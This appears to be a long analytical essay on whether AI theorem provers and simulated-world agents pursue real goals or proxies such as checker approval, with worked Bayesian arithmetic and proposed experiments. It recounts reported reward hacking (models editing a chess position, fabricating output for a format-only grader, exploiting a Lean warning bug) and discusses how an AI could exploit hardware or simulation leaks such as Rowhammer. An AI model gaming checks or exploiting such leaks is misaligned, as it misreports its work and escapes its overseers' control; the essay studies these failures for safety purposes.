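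The validity of a particular file is easier to handle, because the file could have contained other symbols. A state can be active for files that contain valid derivations and inactive for the rest, but then it also covaries with whether Lean accepts the file.

Jerry Fodor proposed a way to break such ties. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses do, whereas horses would cause that thought even if cows didn't. So the thought is about horses. To apply this to the prover, engineers could change Lean to reject certain valid derivations and see whether the state still responds to them. If it does, it isn't simply following Lean's current verdict. But it might be tracking what the original version of Lean would have accepted, and if that version was reliable, those are the same derivations as the valid ones.

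Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander have developed teleological theories, which focus on what explains a state's selection. A heart's pumping and its thumping noise always occur together, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This approach therefore looks promising for the prover, where validity and acceptance also occur together. Training is also a kind of selection, and engineers can inspect its record.

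Selection often has several explanations. Cells in a frog's visual system respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps at them, even when they are pellets thrown by an experimenter. Snapping at such things helped the frog's ancestors survive because they were usually flies. On Millikan's approach, the cells' response means something like "food", so the frog is mistaken about the pellet. The frog is not mistaken on Neander's approach, where the response means "small dark moving thing".

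In the prover's history, acceptance corresponds to food, because it led training to keep the state, and the look of a typical proof corresponds to the small dark thing. Validity has no clear counterpart. A defender of the derivation goal can say that Lean accepted those texts *because* they were valid, but this is hard to test against the alternative. If Lean had followed a different rule, training would have selected a different state. Nobody can say what training would have selected if the same texts had been invalid under the same rules, because that is another counterpossible.

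The defender can add that Lean's function is to detect valid derivations, because engineers built it to do that. Lean therefore malfunctions when it accepts an invalid derivation, and a state that training selected using Lean might inherit Lean's function. This is a reasonable account of what the prover is for, but we can't infer from it what the prover will do when Lean malfunctions.

### Ten bits against two mistakes

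If the rewards fit both goals, what a learner concludes depends on which hypothesis it favoured beforehand. We can make this exact for a Bayesian learner, which updates probabilities on evidence. Let *A* be the hypothesis that reward depends on validity, *B* the hypothesis that it depends on Lean's acceptance, and *D* the record of rewards. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

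Suppose the learner halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, and *A*'s description is ten bits shorter than *B*'s because *B* has to refer to a computer. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of *A*. A million correct verdicts leave these odds unchanged, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

Now Lean wrongly accepts two invalid proofs, and the prover receives a reward for each. If the learner allows a 1% chance of a stray result, each of these rewards has a probability of 0.99 under *B* and 0.01 under *A*, so it is 99 times likelier under *B*. The odds become

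$$\frac{1024}{99\times 99}=\frac{1024}{9801}\approx 0.10,$$

or about 1 to 10. After one mistake they would still have been about 10 to 1 in favour of *A*. The second mistake reverses them, however many correct verdicts the record contains.

Engineers might notice such mistakes and withhold the reward. That would count against *B*, but it would also fit another hypothesis, that reward comes when Lean accepts and no engineer objects. Cohen makes this point about a button that people press to cancel a false reward, since the agent can include the button in its proximal model. If the extra clause adds five more bits, the prior odds are 32,768 to 1 in favour of *A*, and reversing them would take three unnoticed mistakes. Corrections can therefore make the proxy more complicated, but they never refute it.

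*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses no prior probabilities and derives bounds that cover every behaviour compatible with the data. When a prover first gains access to Lean's record, such bounds would have to allow for both leaving the record alone and editing it.

Gradient descent adjusts a single network's parameters in small steps, rather than comparing a list of hypotheses. In reinforcement learning, it does so only in response to what that network does. If the prover never submits an invalid proof that Lean would accept, Lean's bug has no effect on the prover's parameters. Many training methods also compare each reward with the average. Once the prover succeeds on nearly every attempt, these methods change it very little, so whatever goal it has by then tends to stay.

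Rare examples also count for less than they do in the Bayesian calculation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner was therefore a proxy for going to the cheese. Let α be the share of training mazes in which these goals require different behaviour, and suppose that training gets within ε of the best possible average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α, so if

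$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

training can end with that mouse. In their experiments, ordinary training instilled the wrong goal unless separating cases made up about 10% of the total in two environments, or about 1% in a third.

Two mistakes in a million proofs would give an α of 0.000002. They would change the Bayesian learner's conclusion, but they might hardly affect a network. A network's weak response to rare mistakes could protect a derivation goal from Lean's errors and, equally, a printout goal from the engineers' corrections.

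The protection may not last, because a prover partly determines which examples it learns from. For example, a bug that allowed a derivation of 0 = 1 would yield a "proof" of every theorem. If the prover stumbled on such a bug and received a reward, it would become more likely to use the bug again, and could soon be using it in most of its proofs.

### What might favour the derivation goal

Simplicity is the most natural reason to expect an abstract goal. The rules of a proof system are the same on every computer, but a full description of Lean's output when run on a particular machine has to include the machine. The prover also needs the rules to write proofs, so a goal that refers to them adds little to what the prover must represent.

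But the prover could aim for "whatever gets a high score" without a full description of the machine. That phrase is short, and a language model already has the concept of a score. For a system that has to learn Lean's logic from nothing, this description may be much shorter than Lean's rules. The ten bits could therefore favour the proxy, in which case correct verdicts would not help the derivation goal. It is also unclear how strongly gradient descent favours short descriptions. Networks often learn simple patterns first, but a pattern that is simple for a network may not have a short description in a programming language.

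Using several independent checkers would reduce mistakes. Suppose engineers give a reward only if three checkers all accept, and each accepts a given invalid proof with probability 0.001. If their errors are independent, all three accept it with probability 10⁻⁹. The proxy also becomes longer to describe. However, the errors may not be independent, for instance if all the checkers rely on the same faulty translation of the theorem into formal language. Some part of the system also has to combine the verdicts into a single reward, and a prover that can change that reward doesn't need to fool any checker.

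Using different checkers for different tasks would discourage a goal specifically about Lean, but it might encourage one about graders in general. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to encourage the more general goal, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a more deliberate kind of variety, in which an adversary looks for cases where the system falls furthest short of the best possible score, and training concentrates on those. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, this gave the mouse the right goal when only 1% of the mazes distinguished between the goals. They also prove that an ideal version would work under any change in conditions after training, provided the adversary could have chosen the new cases.

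Their method assumes a reliable reward in the separating cases, which the prover's engineers don't have. An adversary that relied on Lean to check proofs would look for theorems that the prover could "prove" only through a bug, and training on those theorems would teach the prover to use the bug.

Engineers could also try to keep the physical setting out of training. With a language model, leaving graders out of the prompt isn't enough. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In about 5% of the episodes sampled, the model's activations still showed signs that it was aware of a grader.

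A prover that starts from random parameters and receives only formal marks as input is a better candidate. Like Cohen's chess program, it would have no easy way to represent the computer it runs on, so it could hardly have a goal about Lean's printout as such. But its goal might only be that a certain pattern of marks appears. While it represents nothing but marks, there may be no fact about whether this pattern is a derivation or a state of a machine. If it later learned about its hardware, it could extend the goal to either derivations or machine states, and nothing in its training would favour derivations.

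## What trained systems have been seen to compute and pursue

Evidence about what a network represents is easy to confuse with evidence about what it acts to bring about. A network can add correctly without a goal, and a theorem prover can tell valid proofs from invalid ones and still submit an invalid one.

### A small network that learned to add

The puzzle about "quus" left open whether a network trained only on example sums is adding or computing something else that fits those examples. Researchers have largely settled this for one very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a loop of 113 numbers, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. As *Mechanistic Indicators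 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses, the network was given only examples, not rules for adding.

The full table of sums has 113², or 12,769, entries. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on the rest, so at that stage it had only memorised the training sums. After a long plateau, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

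Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it used trigonometry. For a few whole numbers *k*, it turns each input *a* into an angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. It combines the two inputs with identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

and then gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

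If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113 and every term equals 1. For any other *c*, every term is below 1, because 113 is prime. So the right answer gets the highest score for every pair, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

This method developed gradually. Nanda and colleagues deleted either the frequencies that the method uses or all the others, and measured how the network's errors changed. Both measures changed steadily before the jump in accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, reports the explanation that training penalises large parameters, so a general mechanism, which makes better use of small ones, displaces a memorising one. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok", or lose the general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural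 Networks* (2025) argues that networks that seem to solve this task differently share one abstract algorithm.

The network uses one mechanism for the whole table and has no separate part that could produce a quus-like exception, which is good evidence that it adds.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and their methods are messier. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent a number *a* as a point on a "generalised helix", which combines a straight line with several circles:

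$$a\mapsto\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \dots\Big).$$

On a circle with *T* = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point, so the position gives the last digit. To add, a model combines the helices of its two inputs into the helix of their sum, much as one adds angles on a clock. Interventions on the models showed that the helix plays a strong causal role in addition and subtraction and also matters for multiplication and division.

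A model could in principle add with the straight line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles improve accuracy, because one of the models, GPT-J, represents the line with a lot of noise. They compare this with people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find its last digit. The second path works like a lookup table, where inputs ending in 6 and 9 favour an answer ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own goals may be no more reliable.

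The small network learned a general method for its table. The models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied use a method that is general in form but noisy, and Haiku combines shortcuts. Calling Haiku's last-digit table a shortcut may be a little unfair, because its hundred entries cover every pair of last digits, and people who add on paper have memorised the same entries. Haiku's rough estimate of size, however, seems unlikely to work for very long numbers.

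None of this settles which goals a network has. The small network can only pick one of 113 answers. Even in a prover that could cheat, finding a general mechanism for recognising valid proofs wouldn't show that it had the derivation goal. A prover with the printout goal also needs that mechanism, since valid proofs are usually the way to get "accepted" printed. To find out which goal a system has, researchers have to look at what it does when the two goals require different actions.

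### Editing the chessboard

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models changed the stored position to one they were winning. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often did this unprompted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

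A game of chess, as a sequence of legal moves, is abstract, and editing a file can't change who wins it. The edit resembles tampering with the record of Mennen's toy world, which changes *m*_T and leaves *s*_T unchanged. So winning the abstract game was not these models' goal, or at least not their only one. It doesn't follow that they had a goal about the file. They may have interpreted "win" as "make the program report a win", which is a reasonable reading of an instruction from someone who has given them access to the whole computer.

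That study used one artificial setting. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In each, a model can score highly by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of the tasks is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

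Every model tested cheated in some way in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. Cheating also rose after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which included mathematics and code with automatic checks. In four pairs of models compared before and after this training, the rate rose by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the models before this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

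Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its environment, or letting it give up, reduced the rate of exploitation substantially but not to zero. If the models had only misunderstood what people wanted, a plain instruction should have eliminated nearly all of the exploitation.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, uses a stricter standard for attributing purpose. Its audit counts an exploit only if the purpose is clear from the model's commands, as when a model edits the program that collects the results. Ambiguous cases are recorded separately. The audit never requires the model's stated reasoning, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. By this standard, editing a stored chess position would count as a deliberate exploit.

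### A prover and a missing warning

The clearest case in formal mathematics involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which has a large version with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. In reinforcement learning, each attempted proof earned 1 if the proof checker Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large version solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates. The small one solved 13 that the large one hadn't. It often used a function called `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into an ordinary number. The paper discusses this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

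Lean users soon noticed a problem, and Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, records how they found the cause. Both of the small model's proofs in the paper's appendix contained the command `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a theorem that completes the current step. If the search fails, the command fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean normally prints a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress that warning and other error messages if the proof also left a certain technical detail unspecified, as using `Cardinal.toNat` does.

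Thomas Zhu, one of the users, found that a file claiming to prove a contradiction would then compile without any complaint. Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the actual checking, never accepted the theorem. But DeepSeek's previous prover had relied on Lean's messages to tell whether a proof had worked, and someone who had worked on that prover expected the new one to do the same. (Zhu couldn't get the second printed proof to compile at all, apparently because of a separate problem with its indentation.)

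DeepSeek had also released 439 proofs for miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. Only one contained `apply?`, and the rest passed the users' stricter checks. DeepSeek had not released its Putnam proofs at the time of the discussion, so the users could not tell how many of those were valid.

### What the prover was doing

This looks like a prover with the printout goal, since it got its proofs accepted without proving anything. Zhu at first thought the combination of `apply?` and the missing warning was a coincidence. He changed his mind because `Cardinal.toNat`, which the trick required, appeared "completely out of the blue" in problems that didn't need it.

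But a prover doesn't need to want acceptance in order to find such a trick. Each round of training used 256 theorems with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts. Suppose the prover happened to write the right combination once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that it would do so at least once in a given round is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{8192}\approx 0.56.$$

The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same theorem. In its usual form, an attempt with reward *r* has the weight

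$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

If the trick succeeds and the other 31 attempts fail, the mean is 1/32 and *A* is √31, or about 5.6, for the trick and about −0.18 for each failure. Training therefore makes the trick much more likely next time, just as it would if the attempt had been a valid proof. This can happen without the prover representing Lean's messages or the fact that the proof is invalid.

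Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, notes that older, rule-based theorem provers work mechanically, without regard to what a theorem is about. A neural network can learn a useful behavior in a similarly mechanical way.

The trick's rarity also counts against the printout goal. Jason Rute, another user, was surprised that the model didn't use it more, because it could have "solved" everything. A prover that had acceptance as its goal and had learned how the trick works should have used it on hundreds of the miniF2F problems. This argument isn't conclusive, because it was the small model that favoured `Cardinal.toNat`, and it may have needed more training before using the trick widely.

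A more innocent explanation is that the prover misunderstood the command. It may have used `apply?` as a mathematician might write "by a standard result" while wrongly believing that one exists. That could explain the failed searches, but not the pointless detour through the sizes of sets. A habit that training reinforced explains both, and is the best of the three explanations. The case would probably be ambiguous by the standard of *OWE-Bench*, since asking Lean to search its library is normal.

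### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A prover's proof can also be accepted when the statement it proves isn't the one people intended. Lean Zulip (2025) describes a miniF2F problem that had been mistranslated into Lean. DeepSeek's prover derived a contradiction and used it to prove the result. One user suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the prover to recognise such errors.

This case is much weaker evidence about the prover's goal than the `apply?` case, though people often list both as cheating. As with the inequality tool that Levine imagines, the derivation is valid and only the approval goal fails, so a mathematician who cared only about derivations would have submitted the same proof.

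Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, complains that language models sometimes replace a statement with an easier one and don't prove that the two are equivalent. The evidence is anecdotal, and the most likely cause is a translation error or a tendency to produce something. If a model did it deliberately, that would suggest it was pursuing approval, or at least a finished proof, more than an answer to the question.

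*ProofGate* argues that reported scores don't distinguish between three faults: a proof that doesn't prove its statement, a statement that doesn't match the original problem, and a problem that is trivial as written. Its audit covers 635 published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also calls for kernel-level checking, which would have caught the `apply?` proofs.

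Even the kernel has had bugs, including one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even a contradiction (Lean, 2026). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) reports that Ramana Kumar had used this bug to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar did so to publicise a rival checker. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the file could find the cheat, and so could Claude. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug outside the kernel. The company had found this bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

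These episodes show that a widely used checker can still accept invalid proofs. People chose to exploit the bugs, so the episodes are not evidence about models' goals.

### Cases that went as intended

Ordinary successes far outnumber exploits. Of DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F proofs, 438 were sound. At the end of 2025, Rute judged that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look good (Lean Zulip, 2025). Axiom Math's prover has solved 264 of the hard formalisation problems on a Lean leaderboard.

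The largest case with a detailed record is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main library, so the agents had not proved an easier statement instead.

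The agents had many chances to make their work easier, because they wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. In one case, an agent pointed out that another had made a false claim about certain coefficients. The second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned proof, although it thought the statement might still be true.

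Mathematicians behave this way too, but checking whether a statement is true would help an agent that wanted only acceptance as well as one that cared about the mathematics, since it saves days of work on something that Lean will never accept. The agents' recorded reasoning doesn't show which they wanted. When the platform accepted one statement, an agent wrote "ACCEPTED! Finally." Later, three agents celebrated within 25 seconds of one another when the platform marked a major theorem as proved. They could have been pleased about the theorem or about the label. The excerpts are also a selection, made mostly by Claude itself.

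Successes of this kind put an upper bound on how often provers cheat when they can, but they don't show whether a prover has the derivation goal or the printout goal. DeepSeek's prover could have used the trick on every miniF2F problem, and about 0.2% of the released proofs used it. The corresponding rate for the Fermat project is unknown because nobody knows which bugs the agents could have found.

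### A test that would separate the goals

To tell the goals apart, researchers need a checker that makes both kinds of mistake. They could alter a copy of Lean so that it rejects one valid rule of inference and accepts one fallacy. They would tell the prover about both faults, then give it theorems that it can validly prove only with the rejected rule. The prover may submit only one file per theorem, so it has to choose between a valid proof that the checker will reject and an invalid one that the checker will accept.

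A prover with the printout goal submits the fallacy. A prover with the derivation goal, in the sense of wanting its own output to be valid, submits the valid proof even though it will fail the check. The behavior of a prover with the approval goal depends on who reads the result, so researchers should run one version where people see only the checker's verdict and another where an expert reads the proof.

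The truth goal needs a separate test because both files contain the same true theorem. Researchers could add a false axiom to the system, such as "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this axiom is false of the standard numbers but creates no contradiction, as the nonstandard models showed. They would then let the prover either submit a one-line proof of the axiom or decline.

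| Goal | People see only the verdict | An expert reads the proof | The system has a false axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printout | Submits the fallacy | Submits the fallacy | Submits the proof |
| Approval | Submits the fallacy | Submits the valid proof | Does whatever the reader would prefer |
| Derivation | Submits the valid proof | Submits the valid proof | Submits the proof |
| Truth | No preference | No preference | Declines |

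Provers also make honest mistakes, so the test needs a comparison. Let *F* be the event that the prover submits the fallacy. The useful quantity is

$$\Delta=P(F\mid\text{checker accepts the fallacy})-P(F\mid\text{checker rejects it}).$$

If a prover submitted the fallacy in 30% of 200 trials with the faulty checker and in 4% of 200 trials with a sound one, Δ would be 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A difference that large would be far too big to attribute to chance.

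The wording of the task could hide the goal that training produced, because "get this past the checker" calls for submitting the fallacy and "write a valid proof" rules it out. A neutral request, such as "prove this theorem", would be better, and researchers could compare its results with those from the other two. They should also withhold any reward during the test, because rewarding the prover's choices would train the behaviour they are trying to measure.

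Much of the raw material for testing a prover already exists. Old versions of Lean still contain the `apply?` fault. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for proof checkers, has examples of invalid proofs that were accepted and valid ones that were not. Its *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains an invalid proof that a checker called nanoda accepted until its developers fixed the checker. Its *Checker "sonanoda"* reports on an experimental checker that rejected all 49 invalid files but accepted only 100 of 102 valid ones. The Arena uses these files to test checkers, but they could also be used to test a prover.

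Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have run a test much like this one, with computer programs instead of proofs. A model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which has a wrong expected answer. It gets three tries, and after each one it sees which tests failed and their expected answers. It can also decline to submit a program. A correct program fails the faulty test, so the model can pass every test only by deliberately writing an incorrect program.

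With easy problems, this was one of the settings where models exploited the task most. This is some evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning will give up correctness for a good result. But the models were instructed to pass the tests, so a model following instructions would behave the same as one pursuing a high score. The proof version would avoid this problem if the models were asked only for a proof.

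## How the physical world can matter again during planning

Suppose training succeeds, and a test like the one with the faulty checker shows that a system has an abstract goal. By Mennen's argument, the system gains nothing from interfering with our world, because nothing here can change the mathematics its goal refers to. But the system also uses its beliefs to plan, and some of its beliefs about mathematics come from a physical computer.

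### A false model that passes its tests

Vanessa Kosoy's objection to Mennen starts with computing time. The rule *F* determines everything that happens in the toy world, but working out what *F* implies for every possible pump would take far too long. A capable AI would therefore look for simplified models of the toy world, plan with those, and test them by running the simulation.

One simplified model might treat the water as a smooth fluid. Another might also treat the toy world as the contents of some memory chips in a larger world, where reading one row of memory over and over can flip bits in the next row, a fault called Rowhammer that real chips have had. The second model is false of the toy world as a piece of mathematics, because *F* doesn't include memory chips. But the AI can test it with a pump whose vibration pattern makes the computer read one row many thousands of times. If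 a bit flips in the number that records the water's height, the water jumps. Only the model with the memory chips predicted this, so the false model passes a test that it should fail.

In the earlier notation, the AI cares about *s*_T and reads *m*_T to learn about it. It can explain the jump in two ways: the state of the toy world changed, or the computer gave the wrong state. If it accepts the first explanation, it will think that tampering with the memory moves water in the toy world, so it will have a reason to act on our world even though its goal is still abstract. If it accepts the second, it will avoid the vibration because vibration makes the computer unreliable.

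An AI that treated *F* as the definition of the toy world would have to attribute the water's jump to a computer error. It could also check the single step in which the jump occurred, which would take little computation. But an AI that judges its models only by what the simulation shows might never make that check, and the check would run on the same computer.

AI systems already exploit flaws in simulations without any model of what lies outside them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move so that the monsters never shot fireballs, which doesn't work in the real game. In an experiment with StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then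 took over and fought for them. These cases support Kosoy's claim that optimisation finds leaks, but they are not evidence that an agent would adopt a model containing our world, since the agents in both experiments could succeed without one.

### Counting bits

Kosoy proposed that a toy world is safe if and only if it is simpler to describe than the physical world and the toy world together. Let *D* be the length in bits of the shortest description of the toy world that doesn't mention ours, and *J* the length of the shortest description of a physical world with the toy world running inside it. The condition is

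$$D<J.$$

This is not certain to hold, even though the second description covers much more, because a short set of laws can generate a great deal of detail. Suppose the laws of our world take 5,000 bits to describe and locating the right computer takes another 10,000. The toy world's rules are in that computer's memory, so they need no further description, and *J* is 15,000.

A very simple toy world might have a *D* of 300 bits, which easily meets the condition. A toy world for testing pumps has to include the properties of steel, rubber and water, so it might take 40,000 bits. The description that goes through our world is then 25,000 bits shorter, and an AI that prefers short descriptions would prefer it.

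Mennen's own procedure tends to make the toy world more complex, because people correct it whenever a real pump fails. To use invented numbers, if the toy world starts at 2,000 bits and each correction adds 500, the 27th correction takes it past 15,000. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the toy worlds most useful for engineering seem to be the most likely to fail Kosoy's condition.

Meeting the condition may not be enough, either. The AI doesn't need a full description of physics to exploit a leak. A crude note about memory chips might add only 200 bits to its model of the toy world, which makes the initial odds 2²⁰⁰ to 1 against the longer model. Suppose that the vibration makes the water jump half the time if the note is right, and one time in a million otherwise. Each success multiplies the odds by 500,000, or about 2¹⁸·⁹. Since

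$$500{,}000^{11}\approx 2^{208}>2^{200},$$

eleven successes are enough to reverse the odds. An AI that has found one working exploit can repeat it eleven times very quickly.

### Fixing the AI's picture of the world

One reply to Kosoy was that programmers could give the AI a fixed picture of the world instead of letting it search through every hypothesis. She answered that planning with such a picture would take too much computation, and that the search through hypotheses is what makes intelligence powerful.

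Game-playing programs are a partial counterexample. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one of its moves broke conventions that players learn as children. AlphaGo searched through moves and learned to judge positions, but it never had to check whether the rules of Go differed from the ones it was given. A system can therefore be very powerful with a fixed model of the rules, at least where applying them exactly takes little computation.

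Applying the rules of Go or checking a step in a formal proof takes almost no time, but simulating turbulent water takes so long that an AI that designs pumps needs shortcuts, and it has to test them. Kosoy's answer is therefore much more convincing for Mennen's engineering AI than for a theorem prover. A prover also uses shortcuts, such as guesses about which lemma will help, but a wrong guess only wastes some time.

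### Influence in and information out

When a critic warned that toy worlds would leak, Mennen asked in which direction. Information leaves the toy world whenever someone looks at the result, which is the purpose of the design. Mennen argued that further leaks of this kind are not a concern as long as the AI has no motive to exploit them. Influence from outside is more serious, because the computer then stops following *F* and the AI is no longer isolated.

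*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes the best-known example of such influence, an evolved circuit that became a radio. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through programmable switches and tested each arrangement on real hardware. The goal was a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without a capacitor, the part that normally sets the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some circuits that scored well produced no stable oscillation. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

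Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, because current escaped through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because programmers have to specify in advance which influences can reach a simulated circuit. This supports Mennen's preference for simulated tests. But Bird and Layzell also simulated one of the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated version didn't oscillate. So it may be hard to build a toy world close enough to ours for engineering, as Shah also suspected.

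A simulation still runs on hardware, but ordinary computers are much less sensitive than these circuits. Digital chips quickly push each component's output to high or low, so a faint radio signal normally changes nothing. The experimenters had deliberately removed such constraints, and their algorithm could rewire the circuit, whereas an AI in a toy world can only change data. The radio example therefore exaggerates the danger for an ordinary simulation. Rowhammer is a closer comparison, because a pattern of ordinary memory use is enough to cause errors.

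### How far error correction helps

Mennen suggested, without being sure, that engineers could make hardware as reliable as they like by spending enough on detecting and correcting errors. Recent work on AI training shows that this is harder than it sounds. *TrainSDC*, a 2026 paper by Xia, Xu and colleagues, explains that error-correcting codes mostly protect stored data. If a chip makes an arithmetic mistake, it can store the wrong answer without the codes detecting a problem. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also describes errors that these codes miss and that stay unnoticed for long periods. The team that trained Google's Gemini estimated that silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks.

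Repeating a calculation catches most accidental errors. Xia and colleagues run the most vulnerable part of the network's computation twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. Together with two safeguards that need less computation, this kept the training of two small models close to an error-free run and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. Mennen's suggestion therefore looks reasonable as a protection against accidental errors.

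Repeating a computation protects less against errors that a search has found than against random ones. A vibration that flips a bit on one machine may flip the same bit on another of the same design. Using different designs helps more, but they can still fail on the same input. The AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs, and that the proof put an expression that the old nanoda accepted in the one place that Lean's kernel didn't check. Independent errors make it unlikely that an invalid proof will pass both checkers by chance, but they don't give the same assurance about a proof built to exploit both.

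Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has since added four more checkers to it. One comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. But de Moura notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this checker still depends on the compiler and other software that run it, so a translation of it into another programming language now serves as a second check. A toy world could be protected in the same way, by running several simulators on different hardware and requiring them to agree at every step. This would make exploitable leaks much rarer but wouldn't prove that there are none.

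### The machine that runs the program

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. If *f*₁ is a program, *f*₂ its interpreter and *f*₃ the world in which it pursues goals, then the outcome is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1)),$$

and nobody can say objectively how well *f*₁ performs by itself. Bennett's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by favouring short explanations. Researchers once thought that AIXI was as intelligent as an agent could be. But the length of an explanation depends on the machine that interprets it, and AIXI comes out as the most intelligent agent only if the measure of intelligence uses the same machine as AIXI does. Bennett adds that computations independent of all hardware exist only if there is a Platonic realm of pure mathematics.

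Designers can address this apparent threat to Mennen's picture of an abstract AI that people merely watch by including an idealised interpreter *f*₂\* in the definition. This makes *f*₂\*(*f*₁) an ordinary mathematical function, which a nominalist could describe as what the machine would do if it never made an error. Mennen claims only that the real machine will behave like the ideal one if the simulation is accurate. Bennett's argument matters when the simulation is inaccurate, because the real program then runs on *f*₂ rather than *f*₂\*.

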